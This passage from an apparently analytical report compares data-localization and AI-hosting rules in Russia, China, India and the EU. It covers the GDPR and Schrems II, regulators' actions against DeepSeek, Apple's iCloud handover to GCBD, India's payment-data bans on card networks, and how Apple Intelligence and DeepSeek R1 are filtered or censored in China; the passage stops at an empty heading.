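India may become stricter about ownership. In September, Cobrapost's *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026) reported plans for a government-backed alternative to American providers. A month later, the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam reported a decision to bring government data fully under Indian control. According to Business Standard's *Airtel seeks sovereign stack to control Indians' data processed overseas* (2026), the telecom company Airtel wants to go further and cover Indians' data that companies now process overseas. Airtel sells cloud services and would profit from such a rule.

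Foreign models have already arrived in India without a law requiring local processing. According to Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026), Amazon now offers Claude and OpenAI models on its cloud and promises to process requests only in its Mumbai and Hyderabad regions. Customers in regulated industries want this assurance, and local servers can also respond faster. The developers chose to offer their models there for commercial reasons, and they could reverse that decision more easily than they could escape a statute.

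### How the EU restricts transfers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to send personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) unless they have one of a few legal grounds. India, by contrast, allows transfers by default. The GDPR does not require companies to store data in a particular place. The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. Without one, companies usually sign standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. The GDPR also allows narrow exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents to a particular transfer.

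EU law restricts member states' power to require data localization. A 2018 regulation bars them from requiring companies to keep non-personal data within national borders unless public security justifies it, and the GDPR prohibits them from restricting the flow of personal data within the EU on privacy grounds. A French hospital can generally send its records to Germany, but it needs a legal ground to send them outside the EU, for example to Virginia.

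Under EU law, as in China, viewing data from abroad can count as a transfer. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because its staff in China could access Europeans' data remotely. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer's logs.

### The Schrems II judgment

The Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, known as Schrems II, in July 2020.

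The court held that the GDPR applies to a commercial transfer even if a foreign security agency may later use the data. It also held that the data must have protection abroad that is "essentially equivalent" to what EU law guarantees. People must keep their basic rights to privacy and to a fair hearing, but the foreign country's laws need not be identical to the EU's.

American surveillance law failed on both counts. The court looked mainly at Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages, and at Executive Order 12333, which governs spying abroad, including on undersea cables. The court found that these rules did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints,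 but she reported to the Secretary of State and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

The court therefore struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision covering American companies that signed up to its principles. It upheld standard contractual clauses, but because a contract between two companies does not bind a foreign government, the company sending the data must check the destination country's law and add safeguards where needed. If no safeguard is enough, it must stop sending the data.

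The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2021 that a company can store encrypted data in a country with excessive surveillance if the keys stay in Europe. But the board could not identify an effective technical safeguard for a cloud service that needs to read the data. Ordinary AI inference has this problem because it needs readable prompts.

This reasoning gives European customers a strong reason to ask for local inference when no adequacy decision covers the developer. But an American developer would still be subject to American orders even with local inference.

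### What replaced Privacy Shield

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits American surveillance to what is "necessary and proportionate" and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Because of these changes, the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. An American developer that certifies under it can receive Europeans' prompts without a separate assessment of American law.

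The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the new review court was not independent. He lost in September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice, which had already struck down Privacy Shield and its predecessor, Safe Harbor.

The General Court assessed the framework on the facts as of July 2023, so it did not decide whether later events had weakened the framework. In January 2025, for example, President Trump removed the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board, which left the board without a quorum. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend the decision. If the framework ended, developers would again have to rely on contractual clauses and face the problem of readable prompts, although the clauses would benefit from any reforms that remained in force.

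### The DeepSeek cases

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to an AI service run from abroad, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had become popular worldwide that month. According to Bronsky, Brisov and colleagues (2026) in *Information Technology 2026*, the Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected, what it had trained its models on and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that the GDPR did not apply because it did not operate in Italy. On 30 January the Garante rejected that argument, because DeepSeek clearly offered its service to Italians, and ordered it to stop processing their data.

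The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek had failed to appoint a representative in the EU, and it treated storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. Bronsky and colleagues trace the Garante's action to these duties, although people often describe it as a ban on transfers to China.

A gap in the transfer rules may help explain this. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer takes place when one organization passes data to another. If an Italian types a message directly into a Chinese company's website, that alone is not a transfer, even though the rest of the GDPR may apply. An Irish subsidiary does make a transfer when it sends users' prompts to its parent, a developer in California.

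The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, applied the EU's data transfer rules to DeepSeek. She concluded that the company was passing German users' data to processors in China without showing that the data had equivalent protection there, and she pointed to the Chinese authorities' wide rights of access. After DeepSeek failed to comply with a request to fix this or withdraw its app, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. EU law required the two companies to review her report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

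Neither authority needed a DeepSeek server in Europe to act. But their measures concerned the company's own service and could not stop others from running the model, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A German company can download them and run the model in Munich without sending anything to China.

### Protection from foreign governments

The GDPR covers personal data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds a rule for other data that cloud companies hold in the EU, such as industrial records. Under Article 32, these companies must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining the data where this would conflict with EU or national law. They may comply with a foreign court order if it rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, they may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review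 the company's objections.

This duty could arguably protect a developer's weights on a rented European server, at least if the weights contain no personal data. It falls on the cloud company and covers only demands from governments outside the EU, so it would not help against a demand from the French or German government. A contractual or technical safeguard also doesn't cancel a foreign order, so an American cloud company could still face the kind of conflict between two laws that China's rules create.

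France tries to avoid that conflict by choosing companies that foreign governments cannot easily command. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme. Since 2022, certified providers have had to be headquartered in the EU and to store and process customers' data there. No single non-European shareholder may hold more than 24% of the company, and non-European shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Certification is voluntary, but a 2024 law gives French state bodies a strong reason to choose a certified provider, because it requires them to protect especially sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by foreign governments.

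American technology can still qualify if a European company runs it. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud based on Google's software. To offer a closed model on such a cloud, a foreign AI developer would have to put the weights on machines that a European operator controls. This is much like the situation in China, though the European operator would face different legal demands.

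The EU has not extended this approach to all its members. Early drafts of a European cloud certificate, known as EUCS, contained similar rules for the highest level of security, but a 2024 draft dropped them after several governments and companies objected. The European Commission then included a Cloud and AI Development Act in its 2026 work programme, aiming, among other things, to set common rules for public purchasing of cloud services. No EU cloud sovereignty law is in force yet. In October 2025, the Commission published criteria for scoring cloud providers in its own purchases, including their ownership and exposure to foreign law, and used them in a €180 million tender.

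### The AI Act applies wherever the servers are

The AI Act gives the EU its most direct power over AI models, regardless of where they are hosted. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one with no servers or offices in the EU. Most such companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and for an evaluation it may require access through the API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an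 offence.

An American developer could give the Commission's evaluators an account on servers in Virginia and keep the weights there. The Commission would learn a good deal about the model without gaining the ability to run or copy it. The developer would keep control of its service, though it may have to change the model or leave the market. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them and their physical infrastructure against theft and tampering, so hosting a model in the EU would add another site to secure.

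### Four jurisdictions compared

The table compares the four jurisdictions on the five requirements a localization rule can impose. The EU column includes France's rules where they go further than EU law.

| Demand | Russia | China | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in the country | Yes, for personal data; companies may send a copy abroad after notifying the regulator | Yes, for critical infrastructure and for personal data above a threshold | Yes, for insurance records | No general rule |
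| The only copy in the country | No general rule, but the regulator can forbid transfers | In effect, for covered data, unless the company meets the conditions for export | Yes, for domestic payment data | No, but transfers out of the EEA need a legal ground |
| Processing in the country | For sovereign and national models, and for existing systems in reserved uses until 2032 | No outright ban, but inference abroad counts as an export of data | In government cloud contracts; possible for specified data from May 2027 | Only under schemes such as SecNumCloud |
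| A local operator | A Russian-controlled developer for reserved uses; large foreign services need a local office | Usually, because of telecom licences | No | A European provider under SecNumCloud |
| Locally owned facilities | For sovereign and national models | Often, because of limits on foreign ownership, with exceptions in pilot zones | No | SecNumCloud limits non-European shareholdings in the provider |

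## What happened to earlier services told to host locally

Many of the localization rules in Russia, China and India are older than ChatGPT, and governments first enforced them against social networks, phone makers and card companies. Those companies' experience is only a partial guide to AI because they stored messages, photos and payments rather than models, but AI developers, like them, have logs, accounts, keys and staff. What matters in each case is what the state demanded, what the company moved, what the state then obtained, and what the company could still refuse.

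### LinkedIn leaves its servers abroad

In 2016 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor demanded that LinkedIn store its Russian users' data in Russia. It also accused the company of handling non-users' data without their consent. LinkedIn had about 6 million Russian users and no office in the country. The law firm ZwillGen's *Russia Steps Up Enforcement of Data-Localization Law* (2016) calls the case the first reported use of the data-localization law against a foreign company. The firm had heard that Roskomnadzor refused to meet LinkedIn beforehand, and it cites a presidential adviser who suggested that the case might be a "signal" to larger companies.

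In November 2016, a Moscow court upheld the decision to block LinkedIn, and internet providers blocked the site within days. LinkedIn had not moved any data to Russia, so the Russian authorities gained no access to its records. It had no servers, staff or licence in the country, so it could refuse all their demands, and they could only cut it off from its users.

### Years of small fines

Facebook and Twitter also kept their data abroad despite repeated fines, and Russia let them stay online for years. In 2019 a court fined each of them 3,000 rubles, less than $50, for not explaining how they would comply. The fines rose to 4 million rubles each in 2020. In August 2021 Facebook had to pay 15 million rubles ($200,000), Twitter 17 million and WhatsApp 4 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines U.S. Web Giants for Breaching Data Storage Law* (2021). Google had received its first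 such fine a month earlier.

Roskomnadzor said at the time that other companies had begun to comply, including Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, PayPal and Booking.com. That statement gives little indication of how much data they moved. By early 2019, Apple had told Roskomnadzor that it stored some customer data in Russia, and its filing listed contact details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. A Moscow court still fined Apple 2 million rubles in July 2022 for not keeping Russians' data in the country.

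In the second half of 2020, Apple received 22 requests from Russia about customers' accounts. It provided details such as names or transactions in nine cases, but did not provide the content of any account. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can keep a customer database in a country without giving the police access to its users' photos and backups.

Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) attributes the blocks to speech about the war and Facebook's treatment of Russian state media, not to where the companies stored data. Data storage became a reason for blocking again in August 2024, and the authorities have since blocked several messengers, including Signal, Viber and Discord, for failing to store users' data in Russia and disclose it. Storing Signal's data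 in Russia would not have let the authorities read its messages, because only its users have the keys.

Blocking foreign services may still have brought the state more data indirectly. Human Rights Watch found that it pushed a growing number of Russians onto domestic platforms, where their data is more likely to reach the police. A foreign company that refuses to host locally can protect the records it holds, but not the data its users give to a Russian competitor after they leave.

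### Threats over a voting app

In September 2021 Russia forced Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores by threatening the companies' employees, a demand unrelated to data storage. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had released the app to tell voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities wanted it removed before the parliamentary election, and both companies removed it on 17 September, the first day of voting.

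The New York Times reported that officials had threatened to prosecute specific employees in Russia. The Washington Post later reported that men Google believed to be FSB agents went to the home of the company's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the men found her there. Apple's main representative in Moscow reportedly had a similar experience.

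Neither company had to move a server or hand over users' data, but continuing to refuse would have left their employees in danger. An AI developer with a small sales office but no servers in a country could face the same kind of threat, perhaps over what its chatbot tells people about an election.

### The end of Google's Russian subsidiary

In December 2021 a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion rubles, about $98 million at the time, for repeatedly failing to delete content that Russia had banned. The court based the amount on Google's revenue in Russia, which made it hundreds of times larger than the localization fines. In spring 2022 the authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, and Google said the subsidiary could no longer pay its staff or suppliers. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy that June, and a court declared it insolvent in October 2023.

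The state obtained money and ended Google's business in Russia. No public evidence suggests that it also gained access to Gmail accounts or search records, and Google ran both services from abroad. Google kept offering Russians its free services, including YouTube, and kept refusing many demands to remove videos.

To make YouTube load faster, Google had placed servers with copies of popular videos inside Russian internet providers' networks. When YouTube became very slow from July 2024, officials mostly blamed faults in these servers. Google denied this, and experts cited by Human Rights Watch believe the state was using its own filtering equipment to block the site. Roskomnadzor itself later spoke of "taking measures" against YouTube over violations of Russian law.

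### Apple hands over iCloud in China

Apple went much further in China than it did in Russia. In 2017 it announced that it would open a data center with a partner in Guizhou province to comply with the Cybersecurity Law and the licensing rules for cloud services. In January 2018 it told customers in mainland China that this partner, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), would run their iCloud service from 28 February. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) describes GCBD as state-owned and puts the planned investment at $1 billion. GCBD would store customers' iCloud photos, videos, documents and backups.

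*Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that Apple promised to keep the same encryption and not to build a "backdoor". Customers who did not want their data stored in China could deactivate iCloud.

Apple still controls part of the service. Under Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, GCBD provides iCloud and stores users' content, but Apple provides the accounts people use to log in and owns the software or licenses it from others. GCBD can suspend a user's iCloud service and Apple can suspend the account, and either can do so at a government agency's request.

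### Who holds the keys

Storing encrypted files in China would not let anyone there read them without the keys. In *Apple in China* (2018), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that Apple already stored most iCloud data with companies such as Amazon and Google, which could not read the files because Apple held the keys. GCBD could have worked the same way, with the keys kept in the United States. But Green doubted that the Chinese authorities would accept this, because they would need Apple's cooperation to read anything and Apple could instantly wipe every Chinese account.

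He proposed a simple test of who controls the keys. If Apple can restore a user's data after she destroys her phone and forgets her password, it must be able to decrypt the data without her, and a government could order it to do so. Most of iCloud worked this way in 2018. The main exception was the service for saved passwords, whose keys Apple kept in special hardware that it could not open.

In February 2018 Apple confirmed that it would keep the iCloud keys for Chinese accounts in China. *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, warned that this would give the Chinese authorities far easier access to text messages, email and other iCloud data.

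Apple says it controls the encryption keys. Amnesty International responds that the protection depends on when Apple will let GCBD and the authorities see decrypted data, and that GCBD has few, if any, legal ways to refuse a request in a criminal investigation. If Apple's description is accurate, its control of the keys should stop a GCBD employee from browsing users' photos. It protects users much less against an order to Apple's own subsidiary in Guizhou, which must also obey Chinese law.

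### A new contract and a way around US law

The handover also changed which company had a contract with the user. Suppose a detective in Chengdu wanted the photos in a suspect's iCloud account in 2017. Apple held them in the United States, where the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally bars companies from giving account contents directly to foreign police. This rule is still in Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* for foreign governments, with an exception for emergencies. China would have had to ask for help under its legal assistance agreement with the United States, and American officials would have needed a judge's warrant.

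Since 28 February 2018, Chinese police have been able to request iCloud data from GCBD. The Chinese version of Apple's guidelines gives them an email address at the company for these requests. No American judge is involved, because GCBD is a Chinese company answering a Chinese request about its own customer.

According to CNN (2018), the original terms said that Apple and GCBD "will have access to all data that you store on this service" and could share it with each other. The current wording is milder, saying that GCBD "may have access", but it still allows GCBD to disclose content under applicable law.

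### What the New York Times found

A May 2021 New York Times investigation, summarized in *Apple's unholy compromises in China* (Hackett, 2021), found that Chinese state employees handled the servers with iCloud data and that Apple had given in to pressure to keep the encryption keys in China. The newspaper described Apple's contract with GCBD as "a legal shield from American law".

China had also refused to let Apple protect the keys with its usual equipment, made by the French company Thales. Apple built its own device from an old version of the iPhone's software and inexpensive Apple TV hardware. The Times suggested that China might have rejected the Thales equipment because it was too hard to break into. Hackett mentions that China may instead have distrusted the equipment or simply preferred not to use foreign technology. The choice of hardware is a reason to worry about the keys, but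 it does not prove that anyone stole them.

Apple replied that it had "never compromised the security of our users or their data" in China or elsewhere, and that its Chinese data centers had its latest protections. It also said it followed Chinese law and did everything it could to keep customers' data safe, Daily Maverick reports. These statements are consistent with the main finding about the contract, because Apple could keep its encryption intact and still decrypt an account when a lawful Chinese order required it.

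The investigation also covered Apple's Chinese App Store, from which tens of thousands of apps had disappeared over several years. Apple blocked some of them before the authorities complained. Apple ran the store itself, so the state could influence what users saw without a local operator.

### Requests before and after the move

The Times found that in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, Apple did not give the Chinese authorities the content of any iCloud account and challenged 42 of their requests. In the three years after, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests.

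More recent figures show a much larger change. The table compares the last half-year before the handover, from Apple's *Report on Government and Private Party Requests for Customer Information*, with four later half-years. "Content" means data such as photos, email and backups, not a customer's name or a list of transactions.

| Half-year | Chinese account requests | Challenged or rejected | Content provided | Any data provided |
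|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2017 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| July–December 2020 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 77% |
| January–June 2023 | 104 | 11 | 8 | 65% |
| July–December 2024 | 468 | 6 | 103 | 68% |
| July–December 2025 | 441 | 3 | 293 | 88% |

The last column, which news reports usually quote, is misleading. For example, TechNode (2020) reported that Apple complied with 96% of China's requests for account information in the first half of 2019. But Apple had already provided some data in 89% of cases before the handover, when it gave out no content. The number of requests can also be misleading, because a single request may cover many accounts; the 25 requests in early 2019 covered nearly 15,700 accounts.

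In late 2025, Apple reported that it provided content in two thirds of Chinese cases, 293 in all, compared with 26 cases for all the other countries in Asia, the Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Germany made more than 3,000 requests and received content in two cases, while India made 164 and received none.

Apple moved the keys in 2018, but the steep rise in disclosures of content came after the first half of 2023, when Apple reported eight. The handover could still explain the rise if Chinese police took time to start using the new route, or Apple may have changed what it counted. Its reports cover requests that "Apple received", which may or may not include those that police send straight to GCBD. China is unlikely to have sent hundreds of requests through American courts in six months, so the recent figures probably include at least some content stored by GCBD.

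A government can obtain content even when no local company runs the service. No Brazilian company runs iCloud in Brazil, yet Apple provided content in 2,075 of nearly 4,000 Brazilian cases in late 2024. In late 2025, Apple challenged under 1% of requests from China and under 1% from Britain, so the low rate for China doesn't prove that Apple treats it unusually gently.

Apple may still be able to refuse some requests in China. The iCloud terms there describe Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and files. If the setting works as described, only the user holds the keys, so neither Apple nor GCBD can read that data. But most people never change such settings, and this one does not cover email, contacts or calendars.

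### Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds in China

Microsoft and Amazon used Chinese licence holders to run their cloud services in China before Apple did. 21Vianet opened Microsoft's Azure cloud and Office 365 to customers in 2014. Sinnet took over operation of Amazon's Beijing region in 2016, and a year later Amazon agreed to sell it some of the physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million. NWCD runs Amazon's Ningxia region.

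These arrangements separate the Chinese services from the companies' global clouds. A customer needs a different account for each. The Chinese operator, rather than Microsoft or Amazon, is responsible for customers' data and answering the authorities. The American companies still provide technical support, but their software runs on machines that another company administers.

In 2017, Sinnet told its cloud customers to stop using software that let people get around China's internet censorship, and warned that it might shut down their services if they did not. It said that the police and the telecom regulator had asked it to check. Amazon responded that Sinnet was responsible for making sure its customers followed Chinese law. Amazon's own rules did not forbid this software in general, but Sinnet could ban it in China without Amazon's agreement.

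These clouds have no public figures like the ones Apple publishes for iCloud. Requests to 21Vianet or Sinnet concern the Chinese companies' own customers, so Microsoft and Amazon can truthfully say they did not receive them. The amount of data the Chinese authorities have obtained this way is unknown.

### Card networks in India

The Reserve Bank of India used a different penalty to enforce its 2018 rule on payment data. It let card networks keep their existing Indian customers but barred them from adding new ones. The ban on American Express and Diners Club took effect on 1 May 2021, and the ban on Mastercard on 22 July.

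People could still pay with the cards they had, so the bans caused the public little immediate disruption, but they were costly for the networks and some banks. RBL Bank, whose credit cards all used Mastercard, quickly signed an agreement with Visa to keep issuing cards.

All three networks satisfied the Reserve Bank that they had complied. It lifted the ban on Diners Club in November 2021, on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express in August 2022. Mastercard had already been storing new Indian transactions at a center in Pune since October 2018, but the rule also required it to delete the copies it held abroad.

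The Reserve Bank got the complete payment records it had asked for and could inspect them in India. It did not take over the card networks. They could still process payments abroad, but they could no longer keep a full history of Indian payments on their global systems. Mastercard warned in 2018 that deleting this data would gradually weaken security. The company had an interest in saying so, but card networks do use past payments to recognize fraud, much as AI developers use logs to find misuse.

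### BlackBerry and the messages it could not read

India's dispute with BlackBerry was about access rather than storage. The Canadian company Research In Motion made BlackBerry phones, whose encrypted messages passed through servers abroad. After the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Indian security agencies pressed harder for a way to read those messages. In August 2010 the government threatened to have phone companies shut down BlackBerry's messaging and corporate email services by the end of the month unless it got access. About a million people in India used the phones.

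The government extended the deadline, and negotiations went on for years. By early 2012 the company had set up a server in Mumbai to handle interception requests. In July 2013 it said Indian phone companies could now give the authorities lawful access to its consumer services, including BlackBerry Messenger chats and ordinary email.

Indian officials still could not get readable corporate email through Research In Motion. Companies ran their own BlackBerry servers and created their own encryption keys, and Research In Motion insisted throughout that it had no master key. Moving a server to Mumbai did not change this, although officials could demand the messages from the companies that had the keys.

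An AI developer would find it hard to copy this defence, because BlackBerry could deliver a corporate email without reading it, while a model needs a readable prompt. Customers who keep the keys to their stored conversations are therefore less protected than BlackBerry's corporate customers were, unless the developer also uses confidential computing.

### What the public record leaves out

The best-known cases are mostly disputes. The LinkedIn case is well known because Russia blocked the site, and the Indian card bans are well documented because the Reserve Bank announced them. There is much less evidence of what happened after companies quietly moved their data, as several on Roskomnadzor's list did. Very little may have happened, or the authorities may regularly have obtained data without outsiders hearing about it.

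Published figures cover only the formal requests that a company is willing and allowed to report. They would not reveal a disk copied in Guizhou or an intelligence agency's secret order to a local operator. This gap is not evidence of secret access. Critics of the iCloud arrangement can point to China's legal powers and the location of the keys, but the public record does not show whether the state has ever taken data outside the formal process.

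Democracies also keep some of these orders secret. Britain can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to be able to provide access to data, and the company may not disclose the notice. The Record describes a notice to Apple that became public when The Washington Post reported it in February 2025. According to the Post, Britain wanted a way to retrieve anything any Apple user worldwide had uploaded to iCloud. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users that month, without confirming that the notice existed.

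## Foreign AI models under local hosting rules

Apple's AI service in China is the best-documented case of a foreign company adapting an AI product to a host state's rules. In India, American developers have started running models locally, mostly to win customers. One of them, OpenAI, has also argued in court that Indian judges have no authority over it because its servers are abroad. The United States has set hosting terms for TikTok that cover the app's recommendation system as well as its data.

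### Apple finds a Chinese partner

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features that summarize messages, rewrite text and edit photos on iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024, but not in China. That November, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told the Financial Times that a foreign company would face a long and difficult process to get its own model approved, and that using a Chinese model the regulator had already vetted would be much simpler.

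This was advice rather than a legal requirement. Lovejoy writes in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China* that Chinese law permits only Chinese models, but the registration rules for chatbots do not ban foreign ones.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen his company's AI after talking to several Chinese firms. The AI features launched almost two years later. In March 2026, before the launch, some Chinese users briefly found the features on their phones. City News Service reported that Apple called this a glitch and said a launch depended on regulatory approval. Users who had already downloaded the model lost access to it, so Apple could evidently disable a model already on a customer's phone.

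China approved Apple Intelligence in July. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the registration on 8 July, and the CAC published it a week later, according to Sina's *国行苹果智能过审！集成阿里千问提供AI能力支持* (2026). Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026) reports that Alibaba confirmed its Qwen model would be part of the service, and that a Baidu spokesperson said Baidu was also working on features. Apple also needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on iPhones, and had them by October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

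Apple announced at the end of October that developers could test the features from 4 November and that other users would get them in December. On 1 December, Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) reported that a third test version was out and that the final one was due that month. At the start of December, the service was approved and in testing, but Apple had not yet launched it to the public.

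### What runs on the phone and what runs elsewhere

Apple has confirmed most of the features. *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, lists live translation, object removal in photos, email and notification summaries, suggested replies, and tools for rewriting and proofreading. The newer, more capable version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is not included. ChinaTechNews, citing press reports, says the image generator Image Playground and the latest custom emoji will also be missing.

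Users can also turn on a connection to Qwen. Siri can then send Qwen questions, photos and documents, and Qwen can write text or identify what is in the camera's view. Apple says it will ask for permission before sending anything to Qwen.

Suppose a student in Hangzhou gets a long email, and her iPhone summarizes it. She then asks Siri about a PDF and agrees to send it to Qwen. The summary may never leave her phone, because the CAC registered an on-device service and Apple says many of its models run entirely on the device. The PDF goes to Alibaba, and the police can ask Alibaba for it under Chinese law, perhaps without Apple learning of the request. Apple's rules on misuse may not apply to the PDF request, since Alibaba runs Qwen.

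Alibaba has promised not to train its models on these requests, but this does not limit what the authorities may ask for. Lovejoy doubted that Apple's usual privacy protections would apply, partly because a guide for Mac users said in August that they would need their own Qwen account. Apple deleted the guide without explanation, and the terms announced in October let users sign in through Apple instead. That may reduce what Alibaba knows about who sent a request, but it would still need to read the request itself.

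Less is known about Apple's own servers. Outside China, requests too demanding for a phone go to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot read them. 9to5Mac's *Report reveals details of how Apple Intelligence will work in China*, summarizing a Bloomberg report from February 2025, says that Apple might process such requests in China on servers run by GCBD, the company that operates iCloud there. Apple has not confirmed this. Sina, citing Chinese media, reports that Qwen will handle the more demanding work and that all user data will stay in China.

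| Part of the service | Where it runs or who controls it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic features | On the phone, at least in part | The CAC's registration |
| Answers from Qwen | Alibaba | Confirmed by Apple and Alibaba; the location of the servers comes from press reports |
| Larger tasks for Apple's models | Possibly servers run by GCBD | Bloomberg's 2025 report |
| Content filter | Alibaba's software on the phone | Bloomberg's 2025 report |
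| Model updates | Apple | Bloomberg's 2025 report; the March 2026 glitch |

### Apple's own model for China

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), relied on three unnamed people, and neither company responded to requests for comment. It did not explain how Apple's model would work alongside Qwen. ifeng's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) notes that Reuters also did not say where the model's original weights came from, so Apple may have built it on Qwen.

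Reuters wrote that Apple would be the first foreign company approved to offer its own AI model in China. But the CAC's July list had seven services for phones, including Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Both can be true if Samsung relies on Chinese companies' models, as it has for earlier phones sold in China.

If the Reuters report is right, a foreign company can get its own model approved in China, at least if a Chinese company helps to make it. That would give Apple more control than reselling Qwen. It would provide little evidence about whether a developer such as OpenAI could safely run its best model there, because a model small enough to fit on a phone is worth much less to a thief, and Apple already ships its small models on millions of customers' devices.

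### Who controls the content filter

The main evidence on the filter is a February 2025 Bloomberg report. According to 9to5Mac's summary, Alibaba was building software for the phone that would check the output of Apple's models and change it to meet the government's requirements. The government could ask Alibaba for changes when it wanted users to receive different information. If a phone detected an outdated model, it would turn off Apple Intelligence until it downloaded the new one.

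MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) adds that users would not know when the filter was active. The filter would apply only to devices sold in China, regardless of where the servers are, so a tourist's American iPhone would not have it even in Beijing.

On this account, Alibaba writes the filter, officials can have it changed, and Apple delivers the updates. Apple could in theory refuse to deliver an update, but it could then lose the whole service, because its Shanghai subsidiary holds the registration and is therefore answerable to the CAC for the service's output.

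Neither company has publicly confirmed these details, and the report is 17 months older than the registration. Apple may have renegotiated the arrangement since then, especially if it now has its own model. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the White House and a congressional committee had pressed Apple about what data it would share with Alibaba and what it would promise Chinese regulators.

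### Censorship in the service and in the weights

A filter around a model can censor it, but a developer can also train the model itself to avoid certain subjects or repeat an official position. DeepSeek's R1 allows a comparison of the two methods because the company offered it both as an online chatbot and as weights that anyone could download.

In January 2025, the magazine Wired compared R1 running in DeepSeek's own app, on the servers of the American company Together AI, and on a local computer. In the app, R1 sometimes began a long answer to a sensitive question, but the app then deleted it and suggested talking about math or coding instead. This did not happen with the other two versions, so the deletions came from DeepSeek's service.

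Running R1 elsewhere did not remove all the censorship. The model still avoided some subjects or gave answers close to the Chinese government's line. When Wired asked a local copy about important events of the twentieth century, the model's written reasoning included a reminder to stress the Communist Party's leadership and avoid the Cultural Revolution.

Later work found the same thing on a larger scale. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused and other models answered. It also tested whether smaller models trained on R1's output had picked up its refusals. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government,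 but its result is consistent with the independent tests.

Someone who holds the weights can train much of this behavior away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these subjects and that its reasoning was about as good as the original's.

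These tests do not show what share of the censorship came from each source. Wired's comparison was small and informal, and all the tests concern models from 2025. But they distinguish two kinds of control. Whoever runs the service can change a filter within hours, but the change affects only that service. Changes made in training take longer and are present in every copy of the trained weights. A state that wants a foreign chatbot to avoid a subject therefore needs influence over whoever runs the filter and does not need the weights. In Apple's case, Alibaba reportedly runs the filter.

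### India and Anthropic's Mythos

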